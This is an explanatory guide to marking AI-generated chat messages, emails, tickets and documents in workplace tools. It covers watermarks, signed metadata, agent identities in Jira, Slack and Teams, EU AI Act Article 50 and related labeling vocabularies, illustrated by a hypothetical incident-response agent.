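# Marking AI-generated messages, documents and records in workplace tools

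## How workplace text loses its origin, and what a mark can record

Provenance marking means attaching a signal to content to show where it came from. For text that AI systems write at work, the signal can be a line beside a chat message, a field in a database, a signed record inside a file or a statistical pattern in the wording. Organizations need these signals because AI systems now write directly into the tools where companies keep their records. Atlassian, which makes the ticket tracker Jira and the wiki Confluence, counts over 5 million tool calls a day through the server that connects outside AI systems to its products. Some of those calls only search or read, but others add text that colleagues may rely on long after everyone has forgotten where it came from.

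### The outage example

A hypothetical company runs checkout pages for online shops, and one afternoon the pages fail for 47 minutes. Mara, the engineer on call, gets them working again and hands the follow-up to an agent, an AI system that uses tools to do things such as send messages, edit files or update records. The agent posts a summary in the team's chat channel, emails a shop that lost orders, saves a wiki page about the incident, updates the ticket and commits a code change that raises the limit on database connections. In all five texts, the agent states that the pages failed because the service ran out of connections, which it inferred from the server logs and nobody confirmed. Mara read the email carefully before it went out, skimmed the wiki page and never opened the ticket. A colleague approved the code change because the tests passed.

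Six months later checkout slows down again. Jonas, who joined the company in the meantime, finds the wiki page and takes the cause as settled. Someone else asks a second agent to investigate, and it finds the page and the ticket and raises the limit again. It is a downstream agent, one that later reads content and uses it for another task. The story is plausible, because when Atlassian announced the general release of its server, its sample search for an AI assistant was "find the latest incident postmortem for checkout failures", and the listed features included creating wiki pages.

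### The basic terms

Provenance is the history of a piece of content: who or what made it, from what, and who changed or checked it. A provenance mark is any signal attached to the content that indicates its origin, whether visible to people or readable only by software. The words "AI generated" beside the chat summary would be a visible label, a mark for human readers.

Metadata is structured data that describes content but is kept apart from what the reader normally sees, such as the author field of a wiki page or the time of a code change. Anyone who can edit ordinary metadata can falsify it. A digital signature guards against this. The signer uses a secret key to compute a value from the data, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed precisely this data. If a single character changes afterwards, the check fails. Content Credentials, the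 signed provenance records defined by the C2PA industry standard, use this method.

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Readers do not notice it, but software with the right key can detect it. Because the pattern is in the words themselves, it stays with the text when someone copies it elsewhere, while metadata is often lost.

The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) describes five methodologies, including two that can establish a text's origin without changing the text. One is logging, in which an organization keeps its own record of what a system produced. The other is detection, in which software estimates from the text whether a machine wrote it.

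### Where the origin disappears

Text often loses its origin as soon as it is written, because the agent acts under a person's account. Atlassian's *When a Rovo agent updates a Jira issue*, a request in the company's own public tracker, describes a user asking Rovo, the agent built into Jira, to change a ticket's estimate of effort from 5 to 3. The agent proposes the change, the user clicks "Accept", and the ticket's history then names only the user as the editor. The same happens with custom agents that have their own names. The requested change is only to the history entry, which would name the agent and add "on behalf of" the user; the agent's permissions would stay the same. Jira already lists its older rule-based automation as a separate actor in the history. If the agent in the outage example worked as Rovo does here, the ticket's history would show an update by Mara, who never opened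 it.

Chat has the same weakness. Outside AI clients that connect through Slack's server send messages with a user token, a credential that lets software act as a particular person. In at least one product, the record depends on where someone makes the request. Anthropic says that Claude Tag, its version of Claude that works inside Slack, acts under its own service accounts when someone calls on it in a channel. In a one-to-one direct message, it uses the person's own credentials, and other systems attribute most of the results to that person. Proposed code changes carry the agent's name in both cases. So Mara's ticket would show a service account if she had made her request in the channel, but her own name if she had made it in a direct message.

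Few organizations have set up their systems to avoid this. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites industry figures that put the share of organizations treating agents as identities in their own right at 21.9%, and the share running them on shared API keys at 45.6%. An API key is a password for software, and when several programs share one, the log doesn't show which one acted. A technical fix exists for a single agent acting for a user. The agent presents Mara's token and its own credential to the authorization server, which issues a new token with Mara in one field and the agent in another. The agent uses this token instead of Mara's, and any service that receives it can verify both identities. The method falls short when one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service along such a chain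 trace it back to the person who started it.

Pasting separates text from the record of its origin, even where the platform recorded it correctly. If the agent posted its summary under its own name and a sales manager copies two paragraphs into a slide deck, the sender's name and the timestamp stay behind in the chat channel. A watermark could survive the move. Anthropic explains in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* that it applies watermarks at the level of the model, so they are present in text from any product and remain after copy and paste. However, two paragraphs may be too short for a reliable signal, and heavy editing can erase it. The sales manager also could not check for a watermark, since Anthropic offers detection only as a private preview to eligible organizations.

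Editing obscures the origin of text in a subtler way. A person drafts a paragraph, has an agent correct it, rewords a sentence and then has the agent shorten the whole. The finished paragraph shows none of these steps, and a single "human" or "AI" label cannot describe them. *Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) points out that even a complete set of saved versions would not settle where the words came from, because correcting a word and deleting it before independently writing a replacement can produce identical before and after versions. The paper presents Reactant, a writing system that records this evidence during writing. Writers place each request to the agent in the document, next to the passage it concerns. The system stores the request and the text before and after, and the agent must declare which new words replaced which old ones. A program then checks that the declared edits turn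 the earlier version into the later one, but it does not verify the agent's account of which word came from which. The trial was small, with three colleagues using the system over four months.

Asking Mara six months later is no substitute for a record. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports an experiment on how well people recall the source of work they produced with or without AI. Participants recalled it best when they had done the work entirely themselves and worst when they had shared it with AI, and they were overconfident in their recall. A record would therefore be most useful for mixed work.

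### What ordinary office files keep

Microsoft Office, the most widely used office software, has only recently begun to mark text. In May 2026, Microsoft's support page on AI watermarks covered images, video and audio. By December, the company had also described a system for text. According to Microsoft (2026), text that an AI model generates in Copilot or directly in an Office document carries a watermark, and files that Copilot creates can carry Content Credentials. These credentials may not last, because the C2PA standard does not yet support the continuous editing, often by several people at once, that is typical of Office documents. Office therefore also writes an identifier into the file's metadata that survives editing and co-authoring.

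The older complaint that office tools leave AI text entirely unmarked is therefore out of date for Microsoft 365, but little has changed for someone in Jonas's position, because all these marks are for software and none appears on the page. The identifier in the metadata applies to the whole file and means only that AI helped to create or edit something in it, so a report in which Copilot fixed one sentence carries the same identifier as one that Copilot wrote entirely. Microsoft warns that rewriting the text, converting the file or saving it in an app that drops the metadata can remove the marks. An incident report that starts as a Word file and ends up as a wiki page has probably been through at least one of these steps.

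### Four questions behind one label

Suppose the wiki page had a visible "AI generated" label. Jonas would learn that a machine produced the words, but he might easily also infer that nobody had looked at the page or that its contents were doubtful. The label conflates four questions: which system wrote the text, on whose behalf, who checked it, and whether it is true. The answer to one does not settle the others. In the outage example, one agent wrote both the email and the ticket update for the same person, but Mara checked only the email. If she had typed the wiki page herself, it might well have named the same unconfirmed cause.

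A detected watermark is evidence that an AI system processed a text, but it does not show that the system composed it. People use Claude to proofread and translate, for example, and Anthropic notes that the output can then carry a Claude mark even though the ideas and the text began elsewhere.

Software can more easily record on whose behalf an agent acted, provided the agent has an identity separate from its user's. This record shows who gave the agent its authority, but it does not establish who is accountable for the result. Microsoft says that its marks do not record who is responsible for publishing a document.

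Current tools are worst at recording whether a person checked the text. In the Jira case, a person approved the change by clicking "Accept", and the history listed that person as the author. A better record would separate approval from authorship and include the approver's name, the time and the exact version approved, so that the approval would not carry over to later edits. It still could not show whether the approver had read every line.

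A mark cannot show whether a text is true. A valid signature on the wiki page would prove that the page had not changed since the agent signed it, but the cause stated there could still be wrong. At most, a mark can help someone check, for instance by pointing to the server logs from which the agent drew its conclusion.

Some researchers doubt that records can settle even the other three. In *Nobody Did This*, Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026) argue that people now develop ideas in conversation with agents, so there was never a clear line between a person's contribution and the agent's for a log to recover. They designed a workshop exercise in which groups receive a finished report, its drafts and a log of every agent interaction. The groups must work out who had the central idea, whose view won a disagreement and who should answer for the main claim if it proves wrong. The organizers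 expect the log to give no definitive answers, but that is a prediction, and they built the materials themselves.

The objection is strong for some work. If Mara and the agent had arrived at the connection theory over an hour of discussion, no record would show whose theory it was. The objection is much weaker for the ticket, where she gave an instruction and the agent wrote the text. Imteyaz and colleagues themselves accept that documentation is useful where the contributions remain separable. In much routine workplace writing, the contributions are separable.

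### Three readers with different needs

Before he acts, Jonas, the human reader, needs a mark he can see on the page without special tools. It would help him most to know that an agent wrote the page, that nobody confirmed the cause, and that Mara is the person to ask.

The downstream agent typically fetches the page as data through a programming interface, so a colored badge on the screen may never reach it, and the data needs to include the same facts as fields. The fields also need to record when two texts share an origin. The wiki page and the ticket agree on the cause because one agent wrote both from one inference, but a reader without their provenance could take the agreement for independent confirmation. Atlassian promotes Jira as a place where every action creates lasting context for later agents, and mistaken context lasts just as long.

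After something goes wrong, an auditor has to reconstruct who did what and under whose authority. Auditors often have evidence that ordinary readers lack. When an outside AI client works through Atlassian's server, Atlassian records the tool, action and user for each tool call in the organization's audit log. Slack ties each request to a registered app and also keeps audit logs. Jonas sees none of this when he opens the wiki page. Coverage is uneven even for the auditor. According to the Jira request, audit reports cannot distinguish the built-in agent's changes from manual ones.

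Ahmetxhekaj (2026), writing for a company that sells document collection to legal teams, observes in *Identifying AI-Generated Content in Data* that prompts and responses are often kept in a separate log with no link to the resulting document, and that the log may expire before lawyers ask for it. An auditor therefore needs an identifier that appears in both the log and the text, and a log that is kept for as long as the record is needed.

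### Who sets the mark

A software platform adds a platform-set mark using the information it has about the sender, so the sender cannot omit the mark. An author-set mark appears only if a person, an agent or a developer chooses to add it.

Both appear in *Honest labels for AI-assisted correspondence*, a 2026 blog post whose author uses agents to answer email and chat. The post's scheme labels messages by whose words the recipient is reading. If the author writes a message, or edits it until the words are the author's own, and then sends it by hand, it carries no agent label. One signature marks the author's words when an agent has refined and sent them, and another marks words that the agent composed under instruction. When in doubt, the author claims less authorship. The author dropped an earlier version, which listed the review steps behind each message, because it was too complicated and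 recipients weren't asking for that information.

The author's Slack connector automatically adds a visible "sent using" tag to messages sent by an agent. The tag is dependable, but it shows only how the message was sent. The signature shows who wrote the message, which Slack cannot determine, but it is only as reliable as the sender is honest and diligent. A sender in a hurry can leave it off, and anyone can forge it by typing it.

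It makes sense, then, to have the platform record which system acted and for whom, and to ask people only for what the platform cannot observe, such as how closely they read the text. The platform can record an agent's involvement only if it can recognize the agent. If an agent signs in with only Mara's credentials, the platform can record only Mara's name. If Mara pastes in a paragraph from a chatbot in another window, the platform treats the text as typed by a person, and the only marks left are the watermark, if the passage is long enough to hold one, and any label Mara adds.

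## Deciding what to mark: legal duties and degrees of AI involvement

Before an organization chooses a format for its marks, it has to decide which texts need one and how to describe text that a person and an AI system wrote together. The law settles part of this. The most detailed rules for text are in Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies whose systems were already on the market by then had a grace period to start marking output, which has just ended on 2 December 2026. Nobody has to mark text generated before August, so a company wiki may hold years of AI text that the marking rules don't cover.

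### Who has to mark what

The Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its professional work. One company can be both. If Mara's employer builds an incident agent and runs it under the company's name, the employer has a provider's duties even though it never sells software.

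For text, providers must design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, and must mark the text their systems generate in a machine-readable format that others can detect. Deployers have to visibly label text that an AI generated or manipulated only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

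A provider need not mark output if the system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially change the user's input. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply these exceptions to common tasks. Spelling and grammar correction, light polishing and translation need no mark, but summaries do, as does rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. Many tasks fall between these examples, and the guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026), published four days before the guidelines, predicted that the boundary would remain highly dependent on the facts. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but the law firm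 Faegre Drinker (2026) expects national authorities to use the guidelines as their main reference.

The guidelines also exclude several common agent outputs: source code and its comments, very short outputs such as single words, and messages between agents that no person sees. The code change in the outage example therefore needs no mark under EU law, and conventions such as the "Assisted-by" line in some software projects are voluntary.

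Deployers are exempt from the publication duty if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge, examine the substance and at least check the facts. A spelling check, an automated review or a quick approval does not count, and the exception no longer applies if an AI makes substantive changes after the sign-off. By this standard, Mara's careful reading of the email would have qualified only if she had checked the stated cause against the server logs, and her skim of the wiki page would not have qualified. An approval button would record both reviews the same way, which is why DLA Piper expects the exception to help mainly organizations that can document a real editorial process.

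### What the Code of Practice asks for text

Providers may choose how to meet the marking duty, but the easiest approach to defend is following the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published in final form on 10 June. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply. The Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July.

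The marks required for text depend on whether its format supports metadata. In formats that do, such as PDF, Word or HTML, signatories apply both a watermark in the wording and digitally signed, timestamped metadata that records whether an AI generated or manipulated the content. The Code does not name a format for the metadata, but IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, concludes that only C2PA fits the description. For free-form text, meaning text with no file around it, the watermark alone is enough.

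Free-form text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) needs no watermark either. A token is a word or part of a word. Most chat messages and ticket comments are below this threshold. The guidelines exempt only much shorter outputs, so the law still covers a 100-word message in principle, but a signatory can leave it unmarked and still follow the Code.

Wiki pages are hard to classify because the Code's glossary gives HTML files as an example of a container and website text as an example of free-form text, and a wiki page is both. A cautious provider would apply both marks when its agent exports a page as a file, and would at least watermark text it sends to the wiki through an API.

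The Code also requires signatories to try to preserve metadata marks on material that their systems take in and transform, which matters when one agent summarizes another's document. They must offer a free way to detect their marks, although they may limit watermark detection for free-form text to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers, a list that doesn't include engineers like Jonas. By 2 February 2027, they must also have a solution that lets people check for watermarks without trying each company's detector in turn. The Code encourages signatories, but does not require them, to log the name of the system, its provider, the time and the type of change the AI made. Logging cannot replace the other marks.

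Deployers who sign the Code agree to label published text with the letters "AI", for example near the headline or at the top. They may label only the part that an AI wrote. The Code encourages them to add the word "generated" or "modified", but the letters alone are enough.

### Text that never leaves the organization

The publication duty does not apply within the company, because the European Commission does not regard professional correspondence or pages on an internal corporate network as published. The incident page would come under this duty only if its text later reached the public, for instance in an investor report on the company's website.

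A provider's system must mark text when it generates it, whether or not the text is published, so an internal wiki page gets a machine-readable mark just as a press release does. Some business tools are exempt, but only if they meet three conditions. The output must be strictly technical, which can include internal documentation. Only a limited, predefined group of professionals within the organization may see it, and safeguards must keep it from reaching anyone else. A dedicated tool that writes maintenance notes for six engineers could qualify, but a general assistant that also writes to customers almost certainly could not.

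The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI applies only partly inside an organization. Under the guidelines, agents should disclose that they are AI and on whose behalf they act. Internal assistants are exempt if they are for trained staff who know that they are using AI, a group that clearly includes Mara. But the reason for the exemption doesn't apply to a colleague who replies to a chat message that the agent posted under Mara's name, because the colleague doesn't know that an AI wrote it. The agent also has to identify itself if it corresponds with the shop directly, but no notice is necessary if Mara properly reviews the email and sends it as the shop's contact.

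Under EU law, the wiki page should carry a watermark, but Jonas probably can't check it, and the company doesn't have to add a visible label. Whether an organization visibly labels AI-generated content internally is largely a matter of its own policy.

### Whether an agent's actions need marks

Agents also submit forms, click buttons and call other services. Chan (2025) argued in *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* that providers must mark these actions too. Article 50 requires marks on an AI system's "outputs", and the Act's definition of an AI system includes "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments" among those outputs. An online purchase is plausibly such a decision. The list of outputs begins with "such as", so it is not exhaustive, and many agent actions are text anyway.

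Chan also appealed to the purpose of the law. When agents like or share posts, people may mistake the activity for human opinion. Marking would take little work, because a web request is structured text, and a provider can add a field to it such as "AI_generated: True". Providers could also sign the field so that recipients could verify it.

Eight months later, the Commission took the opposite view. Its guidelines treat marks as a way to help people recognize AI content, so an action that people do not perceive directly, such as a web request or a browser action, needs no mark. Any text that the action leaves behind for people to read still needs one. Chan had already conceded that deleting one line removes the field without breaking the request, and that a watermark would break a short request whose format has to be exact.

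The Commission's reading will prevail unless a court rejects it, but it leaves a gap, as Chan's example shows. Everyone can see the number of "likes" go up without seeing the request behind the change. Similarly, when an agent such as Rovo changes a ticket's estimate in a tracker, the duty covers neither the request nor the single digit that appears on the page, even though colleagues will plan their week around that digit. An organization that wants to know which numbers its agents have changed has to rely on the tracker's own history.

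### China and California

China's labeling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, explicitly cover text. Services that offer AI writing to the public must show a visible notice in or next to the text and add a machine-readable label to the metadata of the files they generate. This goes further than the EU's marking duty, which requires providers to add only machine-readable marks. The measures are aimed at public services, so they generally do not cover a tool that a company builds and uses only for its own staff.

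California's AI Transparency Act requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio that their systems generate, and to offer users a visible one. These duties were postponed and took effect on the same day as Article 50. The Act does not cover text, so a company that uses agents only for tickets, email and wiki pages has no marking duty under it.

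### Three vocabularies for the degree of involvement

The EU's required marks need to show only that an AI generated or manipulated something. Three vocabularies go into more detail.

IPTC maintains a list of digital source types, which news organizations and C2PA records use. The term `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` means that a generative model created the content, and `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` means that someone combined a model's output with other material. Other terms cover minor corrections by an algorithm (`algorithmicallyEnhanced`) and human work with non-generative tools (`digitalCreation`). None of these terms indicates whether anyone checked the result. The list grew out of news photography, where it is fairly clear what combining two sources means, but this is much less clear for text.

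Abaris (2026), in *AI Content Disclosure Header*, proposes a line of metadata that a web server would send along with a page. Its main field, `mode`, has four possible values:

- `none`: no AI took part in creating the content or substantively changing it.
- `ai-modified`: people created most of the content, and an AI assisted or modified it.
- `ai-originated`: an AI produced the core, and people then reviewed, edited or significantly guided it.
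- `machine-generated`: an AI produced most or all of it, with little or no human review.

Optional fields name the model, the provider, the reviewer and the date. For the incident page, the line might be `AI-Disclosure: mode=machine-generated, provider="ExampleAI"`. Developers should not copy the draft's example, which separates the fields with semicolons. The standard the draft builds on separates entries with commas, so a strict parser would treat everything after the mode as a detail of the mode.

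The header describes the whole page and is unsigned, and readers can't infer anything from its absence. It is one person's proposal, and the January draft was set to expire on 3 August 2026.

Weekly (2026) proposes an HTML attribute, `ai-disclosure`, which a web author could attach to any element of a page. This would suit a wiki page on which Mara wrote the timeline and the agent wrote the cause. The values are `none`, `ai-assisted`, `ai-generated` and `autonomous`. Weekly describes them as aligned with the header and the IPTC terms, but the attribute and the January draft of the header share only `none`. Software that reads both would need a conversion table, and the intermediate values of the two proposals do not clearly correspond.

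### The co-authorship objection

Some critics object to labeling individual texts at all. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, argue that a yes/no label assumes a clean boundary between human and machine authorship that ordinary writing does not have. In one of their examples, a newsroom uses AI to transcribe interviews, summarize background documents and suggest headlines, and editors then choose, rewrite, check and publish. It is unclear which of these steps the label would describe. In another, researchers check every claim in a paper themselves but use a model to tighten the prose. Readers would not learn about that checking from an "AI-generated" label.

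Basing labels on watermarks makes this worse, because a watermark does not weaken in proportion to the human work done on a text. A lightly edited AI draft may still trigger the detector and a heavily rewritten one may pass as human, but neither result shows how much the person and the tool each contributed. Germani and Spitale would rather have people disclose the process, including what the tool did and who verified the result.

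Germani and Spitale's argument is strongest for text that a person steers. They compare AI-assisted writing to a document typed in Microsoft Word, which no one would label as Word-generated. They acknowledge that generative tools differ because they suggest content, but hold that a person still performs the decisive act of selecting and justifying it. No one did that for the outage ticket, and they accept that watermarking suits such fully automated output.

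The usual objection to finer categories is that people could not apply them consistently, even though they would be more accurate. The Code's drafting history supports this. According to the law firm Ashurst, the first draft distinguished "fully AI-generated" content, which an AI produces without any authentic human-authored input, from "AI-assisted" content, to which a person and an AI both contribute. Content that an AI produced from a prompt counted as fully AI-generated. That works for a one-line prompt, but less well if Mara pastes in two pages of her own notes and asks for a report. SCL's *European Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice* reported that the second draft dropped the distinction. AI Central's *What Counts as AI-Generated?* took the deletion as a sign that the drafters could not settle when content becomes AI-generated.

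The optional words "generated" and "modified" beside the EU label keep this distinction. DLA Piper reports that these words made the labels clearer in user tests in several member states. Some detail therefore seems to help readers, even though writers find it hard to supply. A more detailed version of the email-labeling scheme described earlier was too complicated, so its author dropped it.

None of this shows how often two people would choose different categories for the same text. An organization can test this before it adopts a scheme by having a few employees independently classify the same twenty documents. If they often disagree, it should instead ask employees about specific actions, such as whether they checked the facts, because people can answer such questions more reliably than they can judge a degree of involvement.

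### Five items, four classifications

The table shows how the EU's marking duty and the three vocabularies apply to five ordinary pieces of work. The entries for the HTML attribute and the IPTC terms are the nearest fit, because those two vocabularies are more open to interpretation.

| Item | EU marking duty | AI-Disclosure header | HTML attribute | IPTC term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara writes an email and an AI corrects the spelling | No mark | `ai-modified` or `none` | `ai-assisted` or `none` | `algorithmicallyEnhanced` |
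| An AI translates Mara's report into German | No mark | `ai-modified` | `ai-assisted` | `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` |
| An AI summarizes Mara's report | Mark | `ai-modified` | `ai-assisted` or `ai-generated` | `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` |
| An agent drafts a customer notice, and Mara rewrites half and checks the facts | Mark | `ai-originated` | `ai-assisted` or `ai-generated` | `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` |
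| An agent drafts a ticket update, and Mara approves it unread | Mark | `machine-generated` | `ai-generated` or `autonomous` | `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` |

Abaris and the Commission disagree most about the summary. Abaris gives both grammar checking and summaries of human text as examples of `ai-modified`, so the summary gets the same value as the spell-checked email. The Commission puts them in different categories because only the summary changes the meaning of the text. The Commission's distinction is more useful to a reader, because a summary can leave out the one sentence in which Mara wrote that nobody had confirmed the cause.

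Even for the email, two careful people following the draft could choose different header values. The definition of `none` allows AI help that is not substantive, which would include fixing a typo, but the definition of `ai-modified` mentions grammar checking.

The model chose every German word in the translation, but the content is Mara's, so the decision to mark it depends on whether the words or the ideas count. The EU exempts the provider from marking it. However, the guidelines list human-reviewed translations among the texts that qualify for the human-review exception, which implies that a company publishing an unreviewed translation on a matter of public interest may still have to label it visibly.

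The correct header value for the ticket update depends on whether anyone reviewed the text, which software cannot observe. Nobody did, so the value should be `machine-generated`, but a platform that counts every click on "Accept" as a review would record `ai-originated`. IPTC's term would be the same whether or not Mara had read the update.

A company can avoid committing to any of these vocabularies by recording what the AI and the person each did. One field would hold the AI's actions, such as correcting, translating, summarizing or drafting, and another would hold the person's, such as editing, checking the facts or only clicking "Accept". Software can convert this record into whichever terms a law or a recipient requires. A label such as `ai-modified` can't be converted back into the record, because it doesn't show whether the AI fixed a comma or selected what to leave out.

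## Marking chat messages and email

The account that sends a chat message or an email matters more than any label on it. If an agent sends from its own account, the sender's name shows readers that no colleague typed the message. If it sends from the account of the person it works for, the message looks like that person's own, and a label is much weaker because it contradicts the name and photo beside it.

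### The agent's own account or a person's

In Slack, an app's token determines whose name appears on its messages. Ussery (2026), an engineer at Slack, writes in *Bot and user tokens explained* that an app with a bot token, which begins with `xoxb-`, posts under the app's name. An app with a user token, which begins with `xoxp-`, posts under the name of the member who authorized it and can read whatever that member can read. Ussery recommends bot tokens for most features, partly because an app built entirely on user tokens breaks when an administrator deactivates the user. If the incident agent ran on Mara's token, it would stop posting when she left the company.

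Posting with a person's token is a form of delegated access, in which software acts with a user's permissions and other systems treat its actions as the user's own. Microsoft supports this but also offers accounts built for agents. An ordinary software identity in Microsoft's directory cannot have a mailbox or join a Teams chat, so an administrator can give an agent a user account with a name and mailbox like an employee's.

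Microsoft's *Augmenting Delegated Tokens for AI Agent Identity in Teams* (2026), an internal proposal from April, lists good reasons for developers to use delegated access anyway. A separate account took 10 to 15 minutes to set up, needed its own license and counted toward a default directory limit of 300,000 objects. That is too much for an agent that runs for five minutes, and a large company would soon reach the limit if every session got an account. An agent that manages someone's calendar also needs that person's access, even if it can get its own account quickly.

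The drawback is that when an employee's agent posted in Teams with her token, the audit log showed only that she had posted. Developers worked around this by starting the message with a tag such as "[EntraBot]", but anyone can type such a tag or leave it off. Under the proposal, Microsoft's sign-in service would instead add a signed "agentic" entry to the token, which neither the employee nor her agent could remove. Teams would read the entry and mark the delegated message itself, adding an AI badge and showing the agent as a separate participant. Microsoft has since labeled the proposal historical, so it is good evidence of the attribution gap in April but not of how Teams works now.

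Some products combine both kinds of access in one task. Claude Tag normally uses its own service accounts in a Slack channel, but in some organizations it can also use a person's own connections to tools such as a calendar. Anthropic's *Personal connectors in channels* explains that Claude then works with that person's permissions and under their name, but posts the result in the shared thread. If Mara asked for help with her calendar this way, colleagues would see a post from Claude, but the calendar's log would name her. She could choose to approve every result before Claude posts it, or only those that look sensitive. Anthropic doesn't mention any sign on the post that shows colleagues whether she approved it.

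### What the logs keep

Not every log identifies an agent as an agent, even when it has its own account. In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Graeber had an agent with its own account post a link in a Teams channel in May 2026, then traced the message. Teams showed readers that the sender was an agent. The log entry for the sent message contained the account name, channel and time, but nothing to indicate that the sender was an agent. Its `UserType` value was 0, the same as in the entry for the person who reported the message.

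Graeber had to copy the token's identifier from that entry and search for it in the sign-in log, which listed the account's type as `agentIDuser`. A third log showed that the message came from a script. An auditor can repeat this only while the organization still has all three logs.

Microsoft has made agents easier to find in its directory logs. In a June 2026 FAQ, it said that the audit logs did not distinguish agents by default and told administrators to look up each account's type. By September, it had documented an `agentType` property for the audit log and an "Is Agent" filter for sign-ins. However, the directory's audit log covers events such as account creation and does not include the text of chat messages.

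### The "AI generated" label in Teams

Teams also has a label for individual messages from bots, the apps that take part in Teams chats. The developer switches it on by adding a field called `additionalType` to the message:

```json
{
  "type": "message",
  "text": "Checkout failed for 47 minutes. Probable cause: no free database connections.",
  "entities": [{
    "type": "https://schema.org/Message",
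    "@type": "Message",
    "@context": "https://schema.org",
    "additionalType": ["AIGeneratedContent"]
  }]
}
```

According to Microsoft's *Bot messages with AI-generated content*, Teams then displays "AI generated" next to the bot's name, and hovering over it shows a warning that the content may be incorrect. Developers cannot change either text, so they cannot use the label to say who, if anyone, checked the message.

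This is an author-set mark, although Teams displays it. One of Microsoft's software libraries for bots adds the field automatically to AI-written messages, but with others the developer has to add it. In the newer Teams toolkit, a developer calls `addAiGenerated()` on each message. Microsoft's *Best Practices* recommends the label but does not require it.

The label can also fail to appear when a developer uses the documented code. In January 2026, a developer asked on Microsoft's support forum why that code had produced no label. The thread, *AI content label is not appearing when using Microsoft botbuilder Typescript library*, drew two conflicting answers from Microsoft's support staff. One was a code workaround that had produced the label for another user. The other was that the code was correct but Teams, by design, showed the label only for Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot.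 According to the second answer, Teams still stores the field, so an auditor might find it in an export even though no reader saw the label.

Microsoft's June documentation still shows a developer's message with the badge, so the second answer may be wrong or outdated. A company should send a test message and check it everywhere its staff use Teams, including on phones and in channels, which the label did not support when it was in preview in 2024. Until the label appears reliably, the bot should also state in the message text that an AI wrote it.

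A bot can also link to its sources, and for the outage summary a link to the server logs would help readers more than the label. The developer has to put the citations and the label in one entity, because Teams rejects a message that has separate entities for them.

The label's documented field is for bot messages. A bot already posts under its own name, so colleagues have some warning without the label. Readers need the label most when an agent posts as Mara through delegated access, but the field isn't documented for those messages.

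### How Slack identifies apps

Slack attaches the sending app's identifier to messages from bots. Slack's *chat.postMessage method* shows a sample response in which the message has a `bot_id` and the subtype `bot_message`. Software should rely on these fields rather than the displayed name, because an app with the `chat:write.customize` permission can choose a name and picture for each message, including those of a real person. Slack allows an app to use a real person's name and picture only with that person's permission.

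A `bot_id` shows that an app posted the message, but not that an AI wrote it. A script that has announced finished backups for ten years has one too. To record more, a developer can attach metadata, which Slack stores with the message and makes available to other apps in the workspace. For the outage summary it could look like this:

```json
{
  "event_type": "ai_provenance",
  "event_payload": {
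    "agent": "incident-agent",
    "on_behalf_of": "mara@example.com",
    "human_review": "none",
    "basis": "inferred from server logs"
  }
}
```

The field names in the payload are invented for this example, and a downstream agent could interpret them only if the company had agreed on them beforehand. The fields would then show that the cause was an inference, which neither the app's name nor an "AI generated" label does.

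To mark agents' messages for human readers, Slack relies on advice to developers. Slack's *Agent design* recommends naming an agent after its function, giving it a clearly non-human picture, and labeling actions it takes for a user with "on behalf of" and the user's name. The agent should also show a visible notice when the user has not reviewed the content, but the developer has to build it.

Slack also suggests a disclaimer at the bottom of each message and gives code that puts it in a separate block. According to Slack's documentation for posting messages, screen readers default to the main text field and skip the blocks, so developers who copy the code may hide the disclaimer from blind colleagues. The disclaimer should be in the main text as well.

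### When a connector posts for a user

If Mara's agent posted the outage summary through Slack's server for outside AI clients, colleagues would see her name and photo, because that server works with user tokens. On Slack's Enterprise plan, the audit log would contain the event `mcp_slack_send_message_tool_called`, which Slack's *Audit Logs API methods & actions* defines as an AI app having sent a message on behalf of a user. The record is clearer when Slackbot, Slack's built-in assistant, edits a document for someone, because the log entry adds `acting_agent: Slackbot` and identifies the related agent message.

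Colleagues do not normally see that log. Reading it through Slack's API requires a token from an owner of the whole organization. Salesforce, which owns Slack, notes that the API cannot monitor the content of messages. An auditor would still have to match the logged event to the message it produced.

The only visible sign that an agent sent a message may be a line added by the connector, like the "sent using" tag described earlier. Whether the line appears depends on the connector. A customer of Pipedream, a company that links apps, asked how to remove its "Sent via" line in Slack and was advised to set one option to false. An organization that wants a dependable tag should choose a connector whose users can't turn it off, or have agents post under an app's name.

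### Slack's move to ordinary direct messages

Until mid-2026, a private conversation with a Slack agent looked different from one with a colleague because it had separate tabs for the current chat and past ones. On 30 June, Slack's *Introducing the Agent messaging experience* (2026) announced a new format in which these conversations look and feel like any other direct message. New apps can use only this format. In August, Slack's *The next wave of Agent messaging experience* (2026) scheduled the old format's deprecation for February 2027.

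The change is convenient, but it removes a cue that developers did not have to add. Users still see the app's name and picture. According to the documentation of OpenClaw, an agent program that connects to Slack, Slack also marks such an app as an agent. Slack has also introduced a stop button for agents and a list of agent sessions in the sidebar. Someone who opens a conversation with an agent will rarely be confused. Confusion is more likely when the agent writes first, particularly if its developer has given it a human name and face.

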